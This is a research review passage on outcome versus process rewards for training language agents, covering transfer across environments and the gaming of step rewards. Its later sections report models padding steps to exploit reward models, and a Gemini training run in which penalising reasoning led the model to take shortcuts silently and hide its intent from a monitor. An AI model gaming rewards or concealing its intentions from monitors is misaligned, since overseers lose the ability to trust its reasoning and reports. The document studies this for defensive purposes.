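Runs became shorter with training in both studies, which counts against the claim that outcome rewards cause wasteful exploration. BabyAI, one of the five environments, is a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". When Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its easier tasks, the average run fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 and from 625 tokens to 161. In ScienceWorld, Embodied Planner-R1 went from about 20 actions per run to 12.5, and invalid actions almost disappeared within 50 updates.

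The limit on turns probably explains much of this. Xi and colleagues allowed only ten turns per run when training in BabyAI, so an agent that needed more would fail. An outcome reward therefore indirectly discouraged wasted turns, as the theory predicts. Part of the fall is also automatic, because failed runs often continue to the limit. An agent that fails less often therefore has shorter runs on average, even if its successful runs are no shorter.

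An agent that is efficient in a familiar environment may not be efficient in a new one. Xi and colleagues describe an agent trained in ALFWorld that was given a difficult question in SearchQA. It repeated nearly the same search, got the same results each time and never found the answer. An agent trained in SearchQA with the same kind of outcome reward also failed at first, but it then made its searches more specific and recovered. Outcome training in SearchQA had apparently taught this agent to change course after a failed search, which the other agent had no occasion to learn from ALFWorld's household tasks.

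### New types of household task

The most relevant baseline for RLVMR's 83.6% on new types of ALFWorld task would be a well-trained outcome-rewarded agent's score on the same types. The closest available figures are in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four ALFWorld types and tested it on the other two, which were cooling an object before placing it and placing two objects.

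| Method | Average over four familiar types | Cool and place | Place two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 59.5% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 94.4% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the agent's scores on both held-out types by about 15 points, so some of what it learned carried over. But the agent still did far worse on them than on the familiar types. Its scores on the two held-out types also differ widely, so results on types this different from the training ones depend heavily on which types the researchers leave out.

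LaMer, their own method, teaches an agent to learn from failed attempts. The agent has up to three attempts at a task. After a failure it writes a reflection, then starts again from the same initial state with its earlier attempts and reflections in view. An action in attempt n receives credit

G = gₙ + 0.6 · gₙ₊₁ + 0.36 · gₙ₊₂

where gₙ is the reward that follows the action within its own attempt, and the other terms are the total rewards of later attempts. Suppose a success is worth 1, and ignore the small discount for time within an attempt. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, its actions in the failed attempt earn 0.6. If it succeeds only at the third attempt, those in the first earn 0.36. A failed search can therefore earn credit for information that helps later, although immediate success still pays more. The same rewards train the reflections.

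No checker decides whether a reflection is correct or an exploratory step is sensible, so a poor reflection earns credit if a success happens to follow it, as with RLVMR's planning rule. The reflections still seem to help. On Sokoban, the agent succeeded within three attempts 55.9% of the time when it could see both its earlier attempts and its reflections, 56.4% with the reflections alone and 34.8% with the earlier attempts alone.

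The benefit depends on having another attempt:

| Success rate | Sokoban, first attempt | Sokoban, within three | Minesweeper, first attempt | Minesweeper, within three | WebShop, first attempt | WebShop, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 41.6% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% | 44.1% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. Restarting from the same state is especially useful in Minesweeper, because an agent that hits a mine can avoid that cell next time, but a customer-service agent can't restart after charging a customer the wrong amount. The main paper does not specify how many attempts the ALFWorld scores allow, so part of LaMer's lead on the unfamiliar types may come from extra attempts. Both methods trained on similar numbers of attempts per update,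 but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts must run one after another.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to answering questions with a search engine. Their agent, MR-Search, answers, reflects and tries again without finding out whether its answer was right. In training, a program scores the answer from each attempt. The authors call this a process reward, but it checks only the answers, not the searches or reasoning behind them.

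Xiao and colleagues trained MR-Search on two sets of questions and tested it on those two and five others. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat Search-R1, an agent trained only on final answers, by an average of 3.6 points on the familiar sets and 4.0 on the others. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the leads were 5.4 and 7.3 points. The benefit therefore carried over fully to new sets of questions, although the task and the search engine stayed the same. Search-R1 gained little from extra turns to reflect, so MR-Search's lead probably comes from practising reflection and not just from having more attempts.

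### New environments

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The fifth, TextCraft, is a text game about crafting Minecraft items from recipes. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and rewarded each run based on its result, with partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI. The table gives the score in the training environment before and after training, then the average change in the other four.

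| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, elsewhere | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.3% → 87.9% | +6.3 | 28.6% → 86.5% | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 23.7% → 41.8% | +4.7 | 31.2% → 46.1% | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 14.5% → 73.9% | −0.7 | 33.6% → 80.9% | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2% → 91.8% | +4.9 | 26.6% → 92.0% | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 61.8% → 86.6% | +1.4 | 67.0% → 88.8% | −3.2 |

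(The 92.0% for ALFWorld is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same agent scores 97.7% on easy tasks and 97.2% on hard ones, which can't average to 92.0%.)

Agents built on the smaller model gained an average of 51 points in the environment they were trained in, and those built on the larger model gained 41. Both gained only about 3 points on average in other environments, where results varied widely. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained in SearchQA gained 18 points in WebShop but lost 10 in ALFWorld. In one WebShop example, the base model pasted the whole request into the search box, while the SearchQA-trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product.

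The worst result was in the opposite direction, where the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the agent came to depend on the list. If so, the agent failed to transfer even though its earlier successes were not flawed. Choosing from a list of valid actions is a sound way to act in BabyAI, and a step checker there would have accepted it.

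This explanation is incomplete, because the smaller model gained 13 points in WebShop after the same training. The order of training also had large effects. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%. Xi and colleagues suggest that training in an easier environment before a harder one helps. Differences between training runs could also contribute to the gap, and averaging eight attempts at each test task does not remove them.

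Such variation makes small gains from process rewards hard to interpret. VPR's 5.1-point advantage over an outcome reward on ALFWorld is well within that variation. RLVB's gains were larger, but the outcome-rewarded agents in that comparison had barely learned their training games.

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed runs by type of error. In SearchQA, it classed 23.8% of the errors made by agents trained there as guessing or fabrication, compared with 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. Accepting an answer without further checks made up more than 10% of errors in every environment. Outcome training had not eliminated unsupported answers, but without the same count for the base models, we can't tell whether it had made such answers more or less common.

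### Which training environments transfer best

In January 2026, Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld and tested it in the others, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. Success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons.

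The starting models may explain much of the difference from Xi and colleagues. Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld before training, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other to imitate expert runs in ScienceWorld and the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. These models already had some experience in the test environments, so further training elsewhere could cause forgetting. The reward was 10 for success, minus 0.1 for each invalid action, so it included a small process reward.

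Some training environments did less damage than others. The table gives results for the second starting model, with the last column calculated from the published success rates.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average run length before training | Gain in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 steps | +20.2 | −2.2 |
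| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 steps | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 steps | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 steps | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their general ability when the training environment gives them a lot of information to process and requires long plans. Realism seems to matter less. Agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did better in ScienceWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld's household chores, even though the chores look much more like ScienceWorld's laboratory work.

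Four environments are too few to separate these two properties from others. The measure of planning, average run length, is also questionable because every failed run counts as 50 steps, the maximum. It ranks the environments in the same order as the starting model's failure rate does, so it could reflect difficulty of any kind.

A simpler explanation is that an agent forgets more when it learns more. Training on ALFWorld produced both the biggest gain and the biggest loss elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training longer on Sokoban, until the gain reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 points to 4.7, still less than the 6.7 points lost with ALFWorld. The amount learned seems to matter, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between environments.

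Imitating runs before reinforcement learning also made agents forget less in the environments those runs covered, but more in Sokoban, which they didn't cover. After training on Sokoban, the first starting model lost 56% of its WebShop success, while the second, which had imitated WebShop runs, lost 11%. After training in ALFWorld or WebShop, the second model lost about a third of its Sokoban success, and the first lost none. RLVMR begins by imitating annotated runs, so a fair comparison with outcome rewards would have to give both agents the same runs.

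### Irrelevant detail and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether richer observations cause better transfer by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training runs. An ALFWorld agent might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a page from a web shop. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same, but the agent had to pick out the relevant information.

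With the added text, success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The largest gain was for agents trained on Sokoban from the first starting model, whose WebShop success rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. Only one of the 15 results was better than the starting model's, so the added text mostly reduced forgetting. It is still a useful baseline for process rewards, because it needs no step checker and hardly changed how well the agents learned their training tasks.

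The same study also trained and tested agents that chose actions without writing out any reasoning. These agents sometimes did better in the training environment. When trained from the second starting model, they gained 60.7 points on Sokoban, compared with 35.7 for agents that reasoned in writing. In other environments they usually did worse, in 13 of the 17 comparisons with published figures. In the most extreme case, an agent trained on ALFWorld had a 1.0% success rate on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the agent that wrote its reasoning.

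The results for mazes and short puzzles suggested that written reasoning may have little influence on the answer, but it seems to matter a great deal for agents in an unfamiliar environment. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents trained without it learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment. It's also possible that the starting model could not handle WebShop without reasoning, in which case training did not cause the whole loss. The experiment compared written reasoning with none, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning has to be sound.

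### Choosing what to investigate next

Research agents have to explore over much longer periods, and their decisions about what to try next may be a tiny part of the record of their work. In Samanta and colleagues' system, MIRA, one model chooses the next investigation or decides to stop, and a separate agent carries out each investigation. Training changes only the first model, so it can reward decisions about exploration without also rewarding every line of code that follows from them.

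The main reward is the improvement in the best result so far, measured by an evaluation that takes little compute and is available during the research. If the best score starts at 0.2 and three investigations score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, they earn rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.2. As with potential-based rewards, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total of 0.5 depends only on the starting score and the best one reached. The second investigation earns no reward, but it may have ruled out a bad idea, so training also considers how later progress compares with the model's own forecast of how much progress remained.

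Samanta and colleagues trained one version of this decision-maker on finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws and improving neural networks. They then tested it on BNLearn, where the agent works out which variables in a data set influence which others. It solved 84 of 100 tasks, compared with 76 for the untrained system. The forecasting part of the training had included runs from BNLearn, so the environment was not entirely new. The eight-task difference could also be due to chance. Strangely, the same method solved only 48 tasks when trained directly on BNLearn.

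Rewarding measured progress gave better results than rewarding only final success in physics (10 tasks solved, compared with 6) and in neural-network design, where the trained system beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 paired runs, compared with 49. Rewarding only final success did better on formulas (65 compared with 60) and BNLearn (56 compared with 48). The two rewards differed in evaluation as well as timing, so the comparison does not isolate the value of rewarding each investigation.

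### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied only the soundness of the rewarded successes. The studies of outcome training did not report how many rewarded successes were flawed, so we can't link an agent's poor transfer to flawed successes in its training. The methods that improved on ordinary outcome training changed other things too, such as the number of attempts or the text of the observations.

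Sahoo and colleagues proposed a test for coding agents that would come close to showing whether training on flawed successes affects transfer. Copies of one model would be trained on either carefully chosen or randomly chosen successes. The copies would need to be tested in new rooms, on new types of task and in new environments, since transfer differs so much between them. Both training sets would also need the same number of successes from each task. Ding and colleagues found more flaws on problems that a model rarely solved, so choosing only sound successes would otherwise shift training towards easier tasks, and that shift could itself change transfer.

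## Experiments and reports on process rewards that are wrong or gamed

A process reward can also make reasoning worse. This may not be visible in the reward, which can keep rising as the model learns to exploit it. Researchers have usually noticed the problem by measuring something the reward did not measure, such as whether the whole solution made sense.

### Correct steps in an inconsistent solution

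Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, using either an outcome reward alone, process rewards alone, or one of three mixtures of the two. GSM8K includes a worked solution to each problem, so a program could check each of the model's calculations against it. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the worked one.

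The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. The last three columns come from a sample of 45 problems. A solution counts as valid if it has no contradictions, invalid steps or unsupported jumps.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Valid solutions | Extra steps | Steps matching the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
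| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |

The model trained on process rewards alone gave the most correct answers but did worst on all three measures of reasoning. These results contradict the paper's abstract, according to which the model produced more valid steps and more suitable lengths. Its solutions often repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. GPT-4o labelled its errors mainly as contradictions and inconsistent structure, whereas the outcome-trained model's errors were more often labelled as mistakes in derivation and arithmetic.

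The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so a reward for matching every calculation includes something close to an outcome reward, which helps explain the high accuracy. The process reward also helps the model choose the right quantity to calculate. In one problem about crepe paper, the outcome-trained model calculated the area of a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, while the process-trained model correctly calculated its perimeter.

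Padding could also raise the process reward. If a worked solution has four steps and the model writes four steps and gets three right, it scores 0.75. If it then repeats two of the correct steps and the program counts the repeats, it scores 0.83. At six steps, it still avoids the length penalty. But padding doesn't explain why the share of matching steps was lowest in the model trained to maximise that share. The 45 problems may be unrepresentative, or the evaluation may have counted steps differently from the reward.

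Process-only training produced 10 valid solutions and outcome-only training produced 18, a difference that chance could explain in a sample this small. The 90% mixture produced 27, and its difference from process-only training is too large for chance to explain. But Palandye and colleagues trained only one model with each reward, so a second run might have ranked the rewards differently. They also suggest that a small process reward conflicts with the outcome reward, but this rests on the low accuracy of the one model trained with the 10% mixture.

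### The right evidence and the wrong answer

Process rewards alone helped much less on HotpotQA, a benchmark where an agent must combine facts from several articles to answer questions. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for evidence that matched the benchmark's annotated supporting facts. Accuracy was 46.8% before training, 47.3% with this reward alone, 57.7% with an outcome reward alone and 61.4% with both.

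In GSM8K, a correct final calculation is the answer, but an agent can find the right articles and still answer the question wrongly. Measuring the accuracy of the final answers revealed this failure, which counting correctly cited facts would not have done.

Xu and colleagues also built step checkers that need no annotated facts. For questions, the checker searches the source text for the evidence the agent quotes, and for mathematics it tests whether the equalities in the solution are true. Combined with the outcome reward, the question checker raised HotpotQA accuracy to 60.2%, while step scores from a language-model judge raised it to 58.3%. Training used only the outcome reward for the first 50 updates, then gave each group of runs a random mixture of the outcome and step rewards.

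These checks establish only what their rules test, so a model could pass the equality check by writing "2 + 2 = 4" in a solution about something else. Xu and colleagues cap the total process reward for a run at 1, which prevents trivial equalities from earning unlimited reward, but many correct equalities might still hide a poor step.

### Well-written wrong answers

Even when the two kinds of reward are mixed, a run can score well on its steps and still fail. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the maximum of a fraction with four positive variables. Its solution assumed that all four were equal and gave 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was otherwise orderly, and a process reward model scored it 0.736 out of 1.

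Their method, PROGRS, compares such a run only with other wrong runs at the same problem. The advantage of a wrong run is

A = A_outcome + λ(S − m)

where S is its step score, m is the mean step score of the wrong runs in its group, and λ sets the weight of the step scores. A correct run keeps its full step score, with nothing subtracted.

In the example, m was 0.643, so subtracting it reduced the wrong answer's bonus from 0.736 to 0.093. This subtraction matters most when success is rare. If one run in eight is correct, each wrong run has an outcome advantage of −0.38. With λ = 1, adding the raw step score would raise the 3/4 answer's advantage to +0.36, so training would make that answer more likely. With the subtraction, its advantage is −0.28.

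The table compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B models, all trained with eight runs per problem:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 48.8% | 12.3% | 31.3% |
| Outcome reward and raw step scores | 67.8% | 54.0% | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 35.1% |

With 16 runs per problem, the outcome reward reached 69.7% on MATH-500, 5.2 points below PROGRS. Raw step scores did no better than the outcome reward on three of these four tests. Solutions were longer with raw scores than with PROGRS on four of the six tests in the study. On AIME 2025, they grew from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens while accuracy fell. The longer solutions and lower accuracy suggest that the model had learned to write what the process reward model scored highly.

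Only wrong runs lose anything in the subtraction, so it widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The change is substantial because wrong runs had an average step score of about 0.56. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes training less noisy without changing its average direction, but that would be true if every run lost the same amount. Subtracting a single mean from all runs, which leaves the gap unchanged, gave only 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS with the same four runs per problem. Much of the gain may therefore come from a stronger reward for correct answers rather than better use of the step scores.

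When every run in a group fails, PROGRS can still reward a fluent wrong answer, because the outcome advantage is zero and the run with the best step score gets a positive advantage. This may be useful if that run's steps are a good start, but in the example it would encourage the mistaken assumption. The results are also less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS did better than outcome-only training on three tests, including MATH-500, but an outcome-only model beat it on AMC 2023 by 66.0% to 57.0% and had slightly higher averages on both years of AIME.

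### Rewarded steps without progress

Step checkers can fail too. Sin and colleagues' agent sometimes turned on the spot, and counting the steps that added evidence can reveal this. VPR's shortened search made a model worse at Tic-Tac-Toe. Models can also repeat a step to collect its reward again. TP-GRPO, a 2025 training method, tries to reduce this repetition by adapting the reward to the model's ability.

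The simplest process reward for reasoning checks only whether the agent wrote any. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small agents mainly on task success, with a penalty of 0.1 for responses that lacked the required format, which included a marked passage of reasoning. The agents kept writing the passage but made it shorter. In Sokoban, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 updates and to 90 after 200. Some agents earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that were not there.

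Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. On Sokoban, an agent trained without the reasoning passage did almost as well as one trained with it (20.7% compared with 21.5%), and did better when the puzzle used unfamiliar symbols (26.2% compared with 18.8%). Reasoning did help in a one-turn game of choosing between two gambles, where agents trained to reason scored 67.6% on a version with misleading labels, compared with 56.3% for those trained without it. A fall in length can therefore show that reasoning is disappearing, but finding out whether this matters requires a comparison with an agent that doesn't reason.

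Neither measure would reveal an agent that writes long, varied reasoning with no connection to its task. For example, an ALFWorld agent could write "I should review my progress and adjust my plan" after any failed action in any kitchen. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. Researchers often monitor training by entropy, which measures how varied the model's text is. Entropy can stay high during template collapse because the agent may phrase the same generic thought in many ways.

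Their test measures how well a program can match a passage of reasoning to the task that prompted it. The program takes a batch of 64 tasks, calculates how likely the model would be to write the passage in response to each one, and picks the task for which the passage is most likely. If the reasoning fits every task equally well, the program is right only 1.6% of the time, the same as random guessing. A related measure correlated positively with final performance, though only moderately (+0.39), while the correlations for entropy were negative (−0.11 to −0.14).

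Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to groups of runs with nearly equal rewards. The reward then gives training almost no direction, but two other common parts of the training objective still affect the model. One keeps it close to its starting point, and the other encourages varied text. Neither depends on the task, so together they can gradually reduce the differences between the agent's responses to different tasks. Training only on the tasks whose runs differed most in reward reduced the collapse and improved performance.

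A process reward could help in the same way, since it can differ between runs even when they all succeed or all fail. But a reward just for including a reflection would stop separating the runs once every run had one. The matching test would be a sensible way to look for empty reflections in methods such as RLVMR. The *RAGEN-2* experiments studied ordinary agent training, though, so it is still unknown how often reflection rewards produce empty reflections.

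### A penalty on the written reasoning

Other problems arise when the reward depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

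Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

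The 61% refers to the frequency of certain terms, so it does not mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent), there would be 126 at the end (46 silent). Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

Google noticed the problem because it also checked the solutions for signs of hacking; the reasoning alone would have suggested an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning, and not training in general, made the model stop mentioning hacking.

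OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported the same kind of result in 2025. The researchers used one language model to read another's reasoning and look for exploits in coding tasks, which could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. When they made the monitor part of the reward, light training improved the agent, but heavier training taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to exploit the tests, which made the monitor less useful for catching exploits.

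### Checking the actions instead

A small example shows why it matters where the penalty applies. Suppose eight coding runs all pass their tests. Four solve the problem properly, three take a shortcut and mention it in their reasoning, and one takes the same shortcut silently. Each run earns 1 for passing, and a penalty takes that away. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Penalty | Proper solution | Mentioned shortcut | Silent shortcut |
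|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For mentioning a shortcut | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| For taking a shortcut | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Penalising an agent for mentioning a shortcut encourages it to take the shortcut silently as much as it encourages the proper solution. If the penalty is instead for taking the shortcut, it applies equally whether or not the agent mentions it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

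This is the main reply from those who favour checks on actions. VPR and the main version of RLVB already check actions, and Xu and colleagues point out that changing unrelated reasoning text does not change their checkers' scores. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Checking only actions still changes the reasoning. Under GRPO, an update for a good move usually makes the reasoning before it more likely too. In *RAGEN*, for example, the agent's reasoning passages in Sokoban shrank even though the reward never scored their content. If a penalty for shortcuts works, the model will probably also write about shortcuts less often, because that text tends to appear in penalised runs. This would be harmless if the shortcuts themselves disappeared at the same rate, but they may not, so developers still need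 to count them separately.

Other parts of training can also make the reasoning misleading, even without a monitor in the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces, with open models, Anthropic's work on test exploitation that spreads to other behaviour. When training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a common part of GRPO, the model learned to exploit the tests while its reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This is likely because the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text while the test reward still encouraged cheating.

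Action checks also miss some of the flaws that process rewards are supposed to correct. An invalid line in a mathematics solution involves no action to check, so FAPO has to detect it from the written reasoning. Detected errors could therefore have fallen under FAPO partly because errors became harder to detect, and people read too few of the solutions to rule this out. An agent's unsupported guess is easier to detect because a program can identify it from the agent's observations and actions, as in the cup game.
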